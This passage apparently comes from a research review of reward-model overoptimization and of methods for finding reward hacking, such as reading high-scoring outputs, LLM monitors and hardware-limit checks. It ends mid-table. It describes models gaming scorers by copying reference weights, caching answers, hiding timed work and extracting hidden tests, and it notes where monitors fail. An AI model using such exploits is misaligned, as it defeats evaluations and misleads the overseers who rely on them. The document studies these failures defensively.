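A few months before Gao and colleagues' paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) examined high scores using human choices. Bai, Jones and colleagues trained reward models (which they call preference models) with up to 52 billion parameters on crowdworkers' choices between two replies.

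The researchers first checked calibration, meaning whether people preferred the higher-scoring reply as often as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. Models trained only on helpfulness were very close to perfectly calibrated, and models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly under-confident. The researchers then kept only the pairs in which both replies scored above some threshold, and found that the models' accuracy fell as the threshold rose.

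Bai and colleagues therefore expect diminishing returns from training towards high scores, and describe preference models as less calibrated there. But the accuracy figures alone don't establish worse calibration. Excellent replies are harder to tell apart, and the training data contained few of them. Two replies above a high threshold also tend to have similar scores. If their scores differ by 0.2, people would be expected to agree with even a perfectly calibrated model's ranking only 55% of the time. The figures show that the ranking of the top-scoring replies is unreliable, but not that any of those replies are bad, which would do much more harm.

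Their other experiment addresses that question more directly. They split the comparisons into two halves and trained separate preference models on each. They then trained language models against a preference model from one half and scored the outputs with one from the other half. The two scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the score used in training exceeded the held-out score. Larger preference models were more robust to this than smaller ones.

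The gap between the scores reveals errors that come from the particular comparisons in one half, but not errors that both halves contain. If crowdworkers generally liked flattery, both preference models would overrate it, and their scores would rise together. Bai and colleagues call the experiment inconclusive for this reason. At best, the gap measures the minimum amount of overoptimization.

They also compared a trained model's scores with those in the human comparison data. Its helpfulness scores were well within the range of the data, but its harmlessness scores had moved to the extreme upper end, where there were few examples. They conclude that training had gone too far on harmlessness, while helpfulness still had room to improve. A reviewer can easily make the same check, because it needs only the scores. It shows when most of a model's outputs have moved into a range where the scorer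 had little training data, but not whether those outputs are bad.

One of their examples suggests what an error at a high score can look like. A user asks how US presidential elections work. In one reply, the assistant admits that it doesn't know. In the other, it gives a confident, well-organised account with the wrong number of electors. The preference models scored the inaccurate account much higher. The example shows that a reader may have to fact-check a fluent reply to notice an error. It doesn't show how often a language model would produce such an answer, because researchers wrote both replies to test whether the preference models would favour the inaccurate one.

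### Top-ranked outputs on problems with checkable answers

Researchers don't need a second reward model to measure true quality when a program can check the answers. Gui and colleagues used PPE, a public dataset with 32 responses per prompt from four 2024 language models. Its five tasks cover mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, following instructions and writing short Python programs. They scored the responses with 13 reward models, which gave 65 combinations of task and reward model.

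For each combination, they compared the accuracy of the four highest-scoring responses to a prompt with the accuracy of all 32. In six of the 65 combinations, all on the programming task MBPP+, the top four were correct less often than the whole set, so choosing from them was worse than choosing a response at random.

| Reward model on MBPP+ | Rank accuracy | Correctness of top 4 minus all 32 | Best N | Correctness lost between best N and N = 32 |
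|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 0.537 | −0.014 | 2 | 0.059 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.514 | −0.028 | 2 | 0.043 |
| Starling-7B | 0.387 | −0.157 | 1 | 0.165 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 0.464 | −0.039 | 1 | 0.045 |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.452 | −0.114 | 1 | 0.171 |
| Nemotron-340B | 0.477 | −0.068 | 1 | 0.076 |

A best $N$ of 1 means that choosing at random worked better than any use of the scores. One of the six, Nemotron, has 340 billion parameters, so size alone did not prevent this on this task.

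Rank accuracy measures the ordering of all the responses, and a random ordering would give about 0.5. None of the six reward models scored much above that, and four scored below it. They ranked code poorly throughout, so an expert who compared scores with correctness on a random sample would also have found the problem. The theoretical case for top-score review is strongest when a scorer ranks most outputs well and fails only near the top, which was not true of these models.

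In the other 59 combinations, the top four responses were at least as good as the average response. A reviewer reading the highest-scoring responses in those combinations would mostly see the reward model working as intended, along with any remaining wrong answers.

The incorrect programs near the top of the six rankings looked more polished than other incorrect programs. They were about 13% longer and more likely to be valid Python, to define the requested function and to include a description of it, though they contained fewer examples and tests. Gui and colleagues don't claim that these features caused the high scores. But an expert who judged the programs by appearance could easily overrate them too, so reviewers need to run high-scoring code.

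Failure also depended on which language model wrote the responses. The four Llama-3-8B programs that the reward model Eurus ranked highest were correct 13 percentage points more often than Llama's average program, but the top four from Claude 3 Haiku were correct 12.7 points less often than Haiku's average. The other five reward models showed similar reversals. A reward model that is reliable for one language model may therefore fail with another, and the language model changes at every step of training.

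### Whether the top of the ranking gives extra warning

Gui and colleagues also tested whether the top-four comparison predicts trouble. They measured it on half of the prompts and used the same half to choose the best $N$. Then they checked whether limiting best-of-N to that value improved correctness on the other half. They repeated this with the halves swapped, for a total of 130 tests. The limit clearly improved correctness in nine, eight on MBPP+ and one on the science questions.

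The top-four comparison separated these nine from the rest with a score of 0.983, where chance is 0.5. Ordinary rank accuracy scored 0.972, a difference small enough to be chance. Both measures worked because the scorers that failed at the top also failed overall, so these data give no evidence that looking at the top reveals problems that a general accuracy test would miss. A measure that used only the spread of the highest scores, without checking any answers, scored 0.355, which is no better than chance.

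For the six failing combinations, using the predictions to limit $N$ raised correctness on the held-out prompts by about 9 percentage points compared with always choosing the best of 32. The average gain over all 65 combinations was less than 1 point.

### A reward model that saw only the answer

In a separate experiment with much larger sets of responses, Gui and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each of the 500 competition problems in MATH-500 and to each school-level problem in GSM8K. Four reward models each scored the answers with and without the question. Only one of the 16 resulting curves showed a statistically supported decline. When the reward model Tulu-3 8B scored the answers without the question, correctness on MATH-500 peaked at $N=4$ and fell by 0.06 by $N=256$. With the question, correctness peaked at $N=64$, and the later drop was too small to distinguish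 from chance.

Two further tests contradict the natural explanation for the failure, that nobody can grade an answer without its question. Neither replacing the question with the words "[Question omitted]" nor pairing each answer with the wrong question produced a supported decline. The reward model is meant to receive a user's question followed by an assistant's reply, but the original test also changed this format by presenting the answer as though a user had written it. This change may have caused much of the failure. Developers can make such formatting errors by accident, so a failure like this can occur even if the reward model itself has no flaw.

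A reader would have had some clues to the problem, because the top 1% of answers in the failing test were shorter than the others, had fewer equations, and were 2.6 percentage points less likely to put the final answer in the marked box where the checking program looks for it. The program marked them correct 3.1 percentage points less often than average. Since it can't credit an answer it doesn't find, some of that gap may come from missing boxes rather than wrong mathematics. An expert who read the answers could tell the two apart.

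### Declines outside programming

Yu, Wu and Block (2026) found much larger declines on similar problems in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They generated responses with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and mostly scored them with OASST, an open reward model. On GSM8K, the accuracy of the top-scoring responses peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at $N=512$. On MATH-500, it fell from 11.5% to 8.5%. The largest drop was on BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, where accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

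Differences between the reward models can't fully explain why the studies' results differ, because both groups tried the same small Skywork reward model on GSM8K. Yu and colleagues found that accuracy rose and then fell. In Gui and colleagues' experiment, accuracy peaked at $N=12$ and fell by only 0.7 percentage points by $N=256$, a drop that could be due to chance. The responses came from different language models, which is consistent with the reversals on MBPP+, and Yu and colleagues used twice as many samples. The finding that failures occur only in code therefore holds for the PPE data but not for reward models in general.

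Yu and colleagues also trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical GSM8K responses. The network makes larger errors on unusual responses, so its error measures how unusual a response is. Choosing the most typical of 512 responses, without using the reward model's score, gave 80.3% accuracy on GSM8K and 22.1% on BigBench-Hard. Many of the highest-scoring wrong answers must therefore have been unusual, which agrees with the view that reward models fail most on responses unlike those in their training data.

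Several methods try to stop selection before such a decline begins. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) derive conditions under which selecting more strongly by an imperfect score must eventually lower quality. They propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of samples instead of a fixed $N$, and HedgeTune, which searches for the selection strength at which true quality peaks. In their experiments, this kind of hedging clearly outperformed ordinary best-of-$N$.

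*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses only the scores, so it does not require checking answers. According to Gui and colleagues, it estimates how heavy the upper tail of the scores is and uses the result to decide how cautiously to select. They could not compare it with their own method because the PPE data lack the normalised scores that Best-of-Tails needs. Their simpler score-only measure failed, which is a reason for caution about Best-of-Tails but not a test of it.

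### What a gold model leaves out

A gold model measures only how far the proxy departs from another reward model. If both overrate the same thing, the shared mistake raises the gold score. For example, the winning answer to the riddle about holes and water at $N=30{,}000$ was a definition of a pothole. A person would mark it wrong, but its gold score of 0.55 was the highest so far, above the 0.48 for "A sponge".

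Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. They mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball. A gold-model experiment would have treated the raters' mistaken approval as the truth. These curves therefore don't include exploits of human judges' weaknesses, and reward models trained on human preferences are likely to learn those weaknesses.

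Other features of the design probably exaggerate the problem. Some of the proxies were tiny, and small proxies overoptimize sooner. The shape of the curve is therefore better evidence than the exact point where it turns.

### What a fixed pool leaves out

Checkable answers avoid shared blind spots, but the experiments that use them select from responses that a language model has already written. Selection doesn't change the model, so a rare exploit stays rare. Each PPE task has about 16,000 responses, so an exploit that occurs once in a million responses would have less than a 2% chance of appearing in them. At the same rate, it would appear about five times in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million training outputs, and the updates would reinforce it if it scored well. The scarcity of failures in the PPE data is therefore weak evidence that failures would be scarce in training.

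The reinforcement learning experiments of 2022 did let the language model adapt, but the models were far weaker than today's. Gao and colleagues did not think their models could deliberately manipulate the proxy, and warned that the fitted curves might no longer hold for models that could.

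## Case reports of exploits in text scored by a learned reward model

Experiments with gold models and checkable answers show how far quality falls, but a reviewer also has to recognise an exploit when reading an output. Several research groups have published examples from their own models. Some exploits are obvious from a single output. Others look harmless until the reviewer sees the same phrase in many replies, and a few can be found only by checking the content.

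### Gibberish

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model that had learned from people's choices between summaries. To find out how hard they could optimise against the reward model before its scores became useless, they trained a series of models with drift penalties of different strengths. They then asked human labellers to compare each model's summaries with human-written reference summaries.

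With light optimisation, the labellers liked the summaries more. With further optimisation, their approval fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. Gao and colleagues drew similar curves two years later, using a gold model in place of human labellers. The failure also occurred with a metric that was not learned. When the researchers selected summaries by ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, quality peaked sooner and at a lower level.

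The appendix to Stiennon and colleagues' paper prints summaries from a model that had reached a KL divergence of about 250. Best-of-60,000 sampling gives a KL divergence of about 10, though KL figures for sampling and training aren't directly comparable. One post came from a 28-year-old in San Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics. Its summary starts "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ends with a profane demand for a change of policy. Eight summaries of unrelated posts all contain the phrase "negatively effecting" and a run of three question marks, and five of them end with "pls halp". The paper notes that the summaries still convey the rough gist of the posts.

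They also describe the summaries as long, and tests of a later reward model suggest a reason. The 6.7-billion-parameter model was almost as good as people at identifying small edits that improved a summary (82.8% against 84.1%). When the edit also made the summary shorter, however, the model preferred the better version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. A bias towards length may explain the length of the garbled summaries, but not the swearing.

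One such summary is enough to show a reader that something is wrong. Sorting by score doesn't help at this stage because all the summaries have the same fault. Developers might notice it even without reading any, since they watch the KL divergence during training, and a very large value can point to a bug or a broken model, according to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

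Sorting by reward might have helped earlier in training, if the first few summaries to contain the phrases also had the highest scores. But the garbled examples in the appendix all come from the far end of the curve, so they don't show how the phrases first appeared or how those early summaries ranked.

### Stock phrases

Early in their work, Bai and colleagues found that many of their models gave the same exaggerated replies to all remotely sensitive questions. For instance, the models recommended therapy or other professional help to users who expressed any displeasure. Each reply looks responsible on its own, so a reader has to compare replies to different people to notice the fault, which is that everyone gets the same advice.

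Bai and colleagues attribute the habit to the overoptimization of harmlessness seen in the scores. They think this happened because harmlessness is easier to learn than helpfulness. A flat refusal probably earns a very good score on a harmful request, so the model only has to recognise such requests.

The data collection method made the problem worse. Crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful behaviour and, at each turn, chose the more harmful of two replies. Their choices taught the preference model what to avoid, but little about what an excellent reply would look like. Such a reply might explain why the request is harmful and try to talk the user out of it.

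In the same paper, preference models trained only on harmlessness comparisons did much worse than chance on helpfulness comparisons, and vice versa, so the two sets of judgements often favoured opposite replies. A reviewer could therefore probably have spotted the stock advice by taking the replies with the best harmlessness scores and scoring them again with a helpfulness-only model.

Bai and colleagues partly solved the problem by training on more helpfulness prompts, though traces of the habit remained. They also planned to have crowdworkers choose the best reply instead of the most harmful one. In early attempts, some workers had found it confusing to try to provoke harmful replies while picking the least harmful one.

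*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes an assistant that said goodbye more often because it was optimised for a reward model's prediction of whether a user would react to a message with a heart. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% in the baseline model to 2% with moderate optimisation and 2.8% with the strongest. Both optimised models also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

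The change came from the training data. Users generally left a heart to close a conversation, and messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. A goodbye was therefore a sign that a conversation had gone well, but training rewarded goodbyes even when it hadn't. In one exchange with the most heavily optimised model, a user typed gibberish twice and received a goodbye each time.

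That exchange is plainly odd, but most goodbyes are not. A random sample of 100 messages has a 51% chance of including at least one goodbye if it comes from the baseline model and a 94% chance if it comes from the most heavily optimised one, so a reviewer can infer very little from seeing one. A reviewer would need about 600 messages from each model to distinguish the two rates with reasonable confidence. A program can count a word in seconds, but someone has to suspect the word first. Sorting messages by score could help a reviewer notice the goodbyes if the reward model favours them, although the published counts don't show where those messages ranked.

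The third case, from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), did more damage. A reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, and training reinforced the apologies until the run collapsed. The case appears only in a figure and its caption, and the paper's text gives neither the scores nor the share of responses that apologised. The first few apologies would have been easy to overlook, because assistants often apologise.

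Huang and colleagues also observed that responses to the same prompt become more alike late in training, and that the reward model then gives them nearly identical scores. If every response to a prompt apologises, ranking them against each other no longer helps a reviewer notice the apology. A list of the best response to each prompt would still reveal it, because apologies would appear under unrelated questions. The apology might seem natural in a batch-wide list dominated by a few similar prompts.

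Grouping similar outputs may be another way to find stock phrases. In a separate test, Huang and colleagues collected responses to 100 prompts and, for each prompt, sorted them by hand into eight that exploited the reward model and eight normal ones. They compared the numbers that represent each response inside the language model. The average similarity was 0.67 among exploiting responses, 0.75 among normal ones, and 0.45 between the two groups. An exploit could therefore show up as a cluster of similar responses even if its scores were ordinary, but someone would still have to read a few to learn what they had in common.

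### Confident errors

Some exploits have no odd wording. Yu and colleagues show one in an answer to a school problem about laundry. Sarah does 400 pounds, which is four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The task is to find the difference between Raymond's amount and David's. The answer has numbered steps and correctly gives David's amount as 100 pounds, but it then halves David's amount instead of Sarah's to get Raymond's. This gives Raymond 50 pounds instead of 200, and a difference of 50 instead of 100.

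The reward model ranked this answer first out of 1,000. Yu and colleagues also place it at the 99.8th percentile, which doesn't quite match that rank, but both figures put it near the top. Two more high-scoring answers in their appendix contain similar errors. One uses a monthly interest rate as an annual one and also gets the multiplication wrong. The other counts a total of 50 birds over two days as 50 on each day, and repeats the mistake with a later pair of days.

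Yu and colleagues say the reward model scored verbosity as if it were quality. Their examples only weakly support this, because the correct but low-scoring answers to the interest and bird problems also work step by step, and the bird answer is about as detailed as its wrong counterpart. All three wrong answers also omit the special marker that the prompt required on the line with the final number. A simple program could flag that omission, although a correct answer can omit the marker too.

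The laundry answer also shows how ranking within a prompt differs from ranking over a batch. It scored 0.15, the highest for its problem. For a problem about rodents in a pet shop, an answer that scored 0.31 ranked only 976th out of 1,000. If the two scores are on the same scale, a reviewer who pooled the answers to both problems and read from the highest score down would have had to read at least 976 answers about rodents before reaching the laundry mistake.

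Such errors were common among top-ranked answers. At the accuracy Yu and colleagues measured for best-of-512, a reviewer who read the top answers to 100 school problems would find about 28 errors. Not all would be exploits, because choosing the most typical answers instead would still leave about 20 errors. Roughly nine of the 28 therefore seem to come from the reward model's scoring, but a reviewer could not tell from a single answer whether its error was one of them.

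Anyone who redoes the arithmetic can find the mistake about laundry. Spotting the error in the counselling reply from Baldo and colleagues' run, which misread the client, takes more knowledge. Even in an ordinary summary, someone who hasn't read the original can miss an error. One of Stiennon and colleagues' models, trained without reinforcement learning, wrote that a worker's boss had scheduled them for the wrong week, when the worker was not on the schedule at all. A labeller gave the summary full marks for coherence but only 5 out of 7 for accuracy. Stiennon and colleagues expected mistakes to become harder to spot as systems grew more capable.

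### How the cases came to light

In each case the researchers themselves reported the problem, but they say little about how they first noticed it.

| Case | Published scores | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Garbled summaries (Stiennon and colleagues) | None for the printed summaries | Labellers compared summaries from models that the researchers had deliberately optimised to different degrees |
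| Advice to seek therapy (Bai and colleagues) | Harmlessness scores in the upper tail, for the model's replies as a whole | The researchers noticed the habit during the project and used scores to explain it |
| Goodbyes (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*) | None for individual messages | Word counts in three models, followed by a check of the training data |
| Apologies (Huang and colleagues) | "High", without figures | The paper doesn't say |
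| Wrong answer about laundry (Yu and colleagues) | First of 1,000 | The researchers compared scores with a measure of how unusual each answer was, and had the correct answers |

Only Yu and colleagues found their examples by looking at high-scoring outputs, but they relied on the answer key to identify the errors. Those outputs came from best-of-N sampling, so they don't show an exploit spreading during training. None of the other accounts describes a reviewer finding an exploit by sorting a run's outputs by reward and reading the highest-scoring ones.

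Reviewing the highest-scoring outputs would very likely have caught the therapy advice and the apologies, since both scored highly and were frequent. But by the time they were widespread, a random sample would have caught them too. Sorting by score is most useful while an exploit is still rare. The goodbyes are the only one of the five cases where the researchers measured a low rate during training, and they are also the case where a single output is least informative.

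### Reading that found nothing

Teams rarely publish reviews that found nothing, so case reports can't give a success rate for any method of choosing which outputs to read. Suppose twenty teams each read their 100 highest-scoring outputs, and only the two that find an exploit write about it. The literature will then contain two successes and no failures, and it won't show whether the other eighteen teams had clean runs or missed an exploit.

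Researchers who mention reading outputs may not report how many they read. Huang and colleagues hand-sorted a collection of eight exploiting and eight normal responses, but they don't report how many responses they read to find them. They chose equal numbers deliberately, so the collection doesn't indicate how common the exploits were.

Researchers also decide which outputs to print. Bai and colleagues generated 17 replies to each prompt borrowed from another paper and printed the one with the median score. This avoids cherry-picking the best replies, but it would also hide a fault that occurs only in the highest-scoring ones. Stiennon and colleagues printed random samples from their main models and kept the garbled summaries in a separate table. Both 2026 papers propose a remedy and use their examples to argue for it, which is a reason to choose vivid ones.

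Published cases probably overrepresent exploits that are easy to notice, such as a page of gibberish. A reader who mistakes a confident error for good work won't report it. The published cases may therefore make exploits look easier to recognise than they are.

To measure a success rate, a team would have to record every output its experts read, including the good ones, along with how long each one took and what the experts concluded. The experts would also need to read a random sample from the same checkpoints, mixed in with the top-scoring outputs so that they didn't know which were which.

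## Comparisons of high-score inspection with other ways of finding exploits

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, compared high-score inspection with an LLM monitor in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025). The comparison covered only a handful of exploits, so it is stronger evidence of how the methods differ than of which is better.

### Two methods on the same runs

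METR used RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks with graded scores. In one task, the model must speed up a script that trains a language model while keeping the trained model almost the same. The scorer times the script and compares the resulting weights (the numbers that training adjusts) with those of a reference model. A model can cheat by copying the reference weights and skipping the training. The copy passes the comparison and takes almost no time, so it scores far higher than any honest solution.

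METR's staff looked for anomalously high scores and inspected those runs by hand. This differs slightly from reading a fixed number of top outputs, which gives the reviewer outputs to read even if all of them are honest. A search for anomalies may turn up nothing, and it requires some idea of what an honest solution could score.

METR checked the method by applying it, alongside an LLM monitor, to RE-Bench runs by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). The two approaches together found five real cases of reward hacking.

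| | Monitor found it | Monitor missed it |
|---|---|---|
| **High-score rule found it** | 2 | 1 |
| **High-score rule missed it** | 2 | Unknown |

The monitor found four of the five cases and the high-score rule found three, a difference that is not statistically significant. The methods disagreed on only three cases, and even if all three had favoured the same method, a split that one-sided would occur by chance one time in four. If the rule finds a fixed share of all exploits, three out of five is compatible with a share anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

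The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many cases both methods missed. The rule found half of the monitor's four cases. If it also found half of all cases, its three finds imply a total of six, one more than the known five. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. But it assumes that the methods miss cases independently. Subtle cheats are probably harder for both methods to find than blatant ones, in which case the true total is higher.

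Each method found something the other missed, so a team with the resources to run both has a reason to do so, even if later work shows that one is much better.

### Attempts that failed

After finding cheating among the high scores, METR read every run in the affected task families (groups of closely related tasks). It found far more cases this way than among the high scores alone, because many attempts to cheat had failed.

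A failed attempt at an exploit may score no higher than an honest failure. For instance, a model might copy the wrong file or crash the scorer while trying to change it. Inspecting only high-scoring outputs misses such a run, but a reader or a monitor can find it because the attempt is still in the code.

High-score inspection misses failed attempts to cheat, and how much this matters depends on the purpose of the review. To measure how often a model tries to cheat, reviewers have to count the failures too, because high-scoring outputs alone would give far too low a figure. Failed attempts are less urgent during training, which usually makes low-scoring behavior rarer. They are still worth knowing about, since a trick that fails in 30 rollouts may work in the next one.

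METR's procedure suggests a sensible division of work, in which reviewers use high scores to find tasks with a working loophole, then read every output from those tasks to see how often the model looks for it. For example, if a run covers 50 tasks with 200 outputs each and the top scores reveal cheating on two tasks, reviewers read all 400 outputs from those two instead of all 10,000. This approach misses tasks on which every attempt to cheat has failed so far.

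Both methods also raised many false alarms. An unusually high score can come from an excellent solution, and a monitor may mistake an unusual but legitimate shortcut for cheating. So although both methods reduce the number of runs that someone has to read, that person still has to decide which ones are exploits.

### What carries over to training

METR's runs were evaluations, so the scores didn't change the model. In training, reviewers who miss an exploit may catch it later, after it has spread. Scores also rise as the model improves, so a score that looked impossible in the first week may be ordinary by the third.

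*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, treats METR's cases as examples from particular tasks and scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools), not as estimates of how common cheating is. The comparison of the two methods calls for the same caution, because a different set of tasks might have favoured the other method.

A successful exploit should earn a high score outside training as well as during it. If a trick lets a model skip most of the work in a timed task, the result will be suspiciously fast in either case. Several groups have seen this happen with GPU programs, both in training and outside it.

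### Speed-ups that were too good to be true

A kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU) and does one piece of a neural network's arithmetic. Faster kernels save a lot of money, and their speed is easy to measure, so writing kernels has become a popular task for language models. The usual score is the speed-up over PyTorch, a standard software library.

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that it said could write kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as plain PyTorch. Outsiders could not verify the speed-ups, and the system turned out to have exploited the evaluation code. In a statement added to the Hackster article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company apologised and said it had made the evaluation code more robust and was revising its paper and results.

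A later paper from the company, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), shows how much such exploits can distort an average. A new version of the company's system achieved an average speed-up of 3.13x on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a widely used benchmark, but the average fell to 1.49x when the researchers excluded the tasks with known flaws. Some kernels passed every check with fake speed-ups of 50x to 120x.

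Anyone who sorted those results by speed-up would have seen the fakes first. On the more robust benchmark that Lange and colleagues built afterwards, the best kernels ran up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch. A 50-fold speed-up therefore stands out without statistical analysis, while an average of 3.13 looks like a plausible success. This is the strongest practical argument for looking at individual high scores as well as the mean.

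*CUDA-L1* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning run in which the model learned to create extra GPU streams, which are separate queues of work. The timer didn't measure the work in those queues properly, so the benchmark reported an 18-fold speed-up although the computation was no faster. The paper warns that such exploits often take careful human inspection to detect. A reviewer can use the score to decide where to look, but explaining it still requires someone who understands GPU timing.

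### Comparing scores with a physical limit

For kernels, reviewers don't have to guess which scores are too good. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, a benchmark from the chip maker NVIDIA, calculate the shortest time in which the hardware could do each task:

$$T_{\text{limit}} = \max\left(\frac{\text{arithmetic operations}}{\text{operations per second}},\ \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{bytes per second}}\right)$$

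The GPU has to do the arithmetic and move the data, so the slower of the two sets the minimum run time. For one task taken from a real language model, this minimum is 0.06 milliseconds. The benchmark flags any kernel that appears to finish sooner for an audit, because either the kernel has cheated or the calculated minimum is wrong.

An honest kernel could beat the limit by taking advantage of repeated or structured data, because the calculation uses the sizes of the input arrays but not their values. Even this very strict version of the rule can therefore raise false alarms.

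It also misses any exploit that stays within the limit. *Kevin* (2025), a paper on training a model to write kernels, describes a flaw in KernelBench that allowed this. The benchmark ran the correct reference program first, and the kernel under test could then receive the same memory for its output, with the correct answer still in it. A kernel that computed only part of the answer would then pass. The fix was to run the tested kernel before the reference program.

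Suppose the hardware limit for a task is 50 microseconds and a kernel that does all the work takes 90. A kernel that skips a third of the work would take about 60. The hardware allows that time, so a reviewer looking for anomalies would have no reason to open the kernel. If it were the fastest kernel for its task, a reviewer who read the best output for every task would at least see it.

Lin and colleagues use software to look for signs of cheating while a kernel runs, such as unexpected threads or altered timing functions, and a language model to review the code. They flagged 14.5% of the submissions from their own kernel-writing system. Some of those kernels saved the answer during the correctness check and returned it during the timed runs. Others moved work to where the timer didn't measure it.

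New exploits still occasionally get past these checks, so people also review every solution proposed as a new baseline. The baseline for each task is the fastest valid kernel found so far, whose time later kernels have to beat. This is a routine use of top-score review, as the last of several checks. It makes sense to focus on baselines because a false one would distort every later score on its task, while an undetected exploit further down the ranking does little harm.

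### How well LLM monitors work

METR's 2025 comparison used one monitor on one model's runs. *RH-Detect* tests monitors on a much larger scale, but doesn't compare them with high-score inspection. It combines eleven public datasets of hacked and honest outputs. In the main experiment, six inexpensive language models each estimated the probability that an output was reward hacking, for 5,021 outputs from six of these datasets.

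The main measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of hacks a monitor catches against the share of honest outputs it wrongly flags, as the threshold for raising an alarm changes. The area is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen hacked output a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. The best monitor's pooled AUROC of 0.962 means it ranks about 96 of 100 such pairs correctly, and the weakest monitor's 0.817 means about 82.

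"Pooled" means that the two outputs in a pair can come from different datasets, which may make the comparison easier. When *RH-Detect* calculates the AUROC within each dataset and averages the results, the best figure is 0.951.

When exploits are rare, a monitor with a high AUROC can still leave reviewers with many false alarms to read. About half the outputs in the experiment were hacks. At the standard threshold, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrongly flagged 2.2% of the honest outputs and, judging by its overall accuracy, caught about 89% of the hacks. At those rates, it would flag about 45 exploits and 219 honest outputs in the earlier example of 10,000 outputs with 50 exploits, so only about 17% of the outputs an expert had to read would be exploits.

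The monitor's flags and the highest-scoring outputs contain the same share of exploits when exploits score two standard deviations above honest outputs on average. The highest-scoring outputs contain a larger share than the flags if the gap is wider, and a smaller share if it is narrower. An expert with less time could start with the outputs that the monitor rates most suspicious, which should contain a higher share of exploits than the rest.

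The number of false alarms depends heavily on the choice of monitor. GPT-5 Nano, the weakest of the six, wrongly flagged 35% of honest outputs. In the same example, it would produce about 3,500 false alarms, and only about 1% of its flags would be real exploits.

Monitors also had more trouble with long tasks in which a model uses tools over many turns. On the two datasets of such tasks, the four strongest monitors with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate than on the others, and the share of hacks they caught was about 25 to 28 points lower. These datasets also differ from the rest in length, subject and labelling, so tool use may not be the only cause. But coding agents produce this kind of output, and their developers are among those who most need a monitor.

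About 85% of the outputs came from datasets whose creators had prompted the models to produce hacks, and exploits that emerge in training without such prompting may look different. Removing the written reasoning from the outputs also raised one small model's AUROC as a monitor from 0.779 to 0.849 but lowered a stronger model's from 0.977 to 0.950. A team therefore has to test its monitor on its own outputs.

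*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of detecting cheating on programming problems where cheating was easy, and checked them against human review. The methods were a language model judge, extra tests that the model solving the problems had not seen, and a check for changes to the test files, none of which used high scores. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the extra tests added very little.

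METR also tried a monitor with outside reviewers in a pilot with OpenAI. Of the 2,752 queries covered, people reviewed less than 1%, made up of the 15 most suspicious and 10 chosen at random. The random sample is a check on the monitor, but a weak one, because even if all ten queries were clean, the true rate of cheating among the queries they represent could be as high as 26%.

### How much depends on finding the cheats

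In an evaluation published in June 2026, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used exploits more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

METR wanted to measure the model's 50% time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* defines this as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the runs in which it had detected cheating.

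| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Discarding the runs left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

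The table also shows why missed cheats matter. Under METR's usual rule, an undetected cheat counts as a success and raises the estimate, while a false alarm lowers it. A few runs on the longest tasks could have a large effect in either direction. Successes on those tasks are therefore the ones to check first, for the same reason that reviewers check the highest scores.

METR also had outside evidence that the highest figure, a time horizon of over 270 hours, was wrong. Other benchmark results and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The figure was implausibly high, much like a 100-fold speed-up.

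### What each method costs and finds

The costs are easier to compare than the results. Running one monitor over the roughly 5,000 outputs in *RH-Detect* cost less than $5. At that price, monitoring all 102,400 rollouts of the counselling run would cost about $100, though longer outputs would cost more. Sorting by score is free, but with either method most of the expense is the expert's time.

| Method | Main cost | What it finds | What it tends to miss |
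|---|---|---|---|
| Reading anomalously high scores | Expert time | Exploits that worked, including one that METR's monitor missed | Failed attempts and exploits with believable scores |
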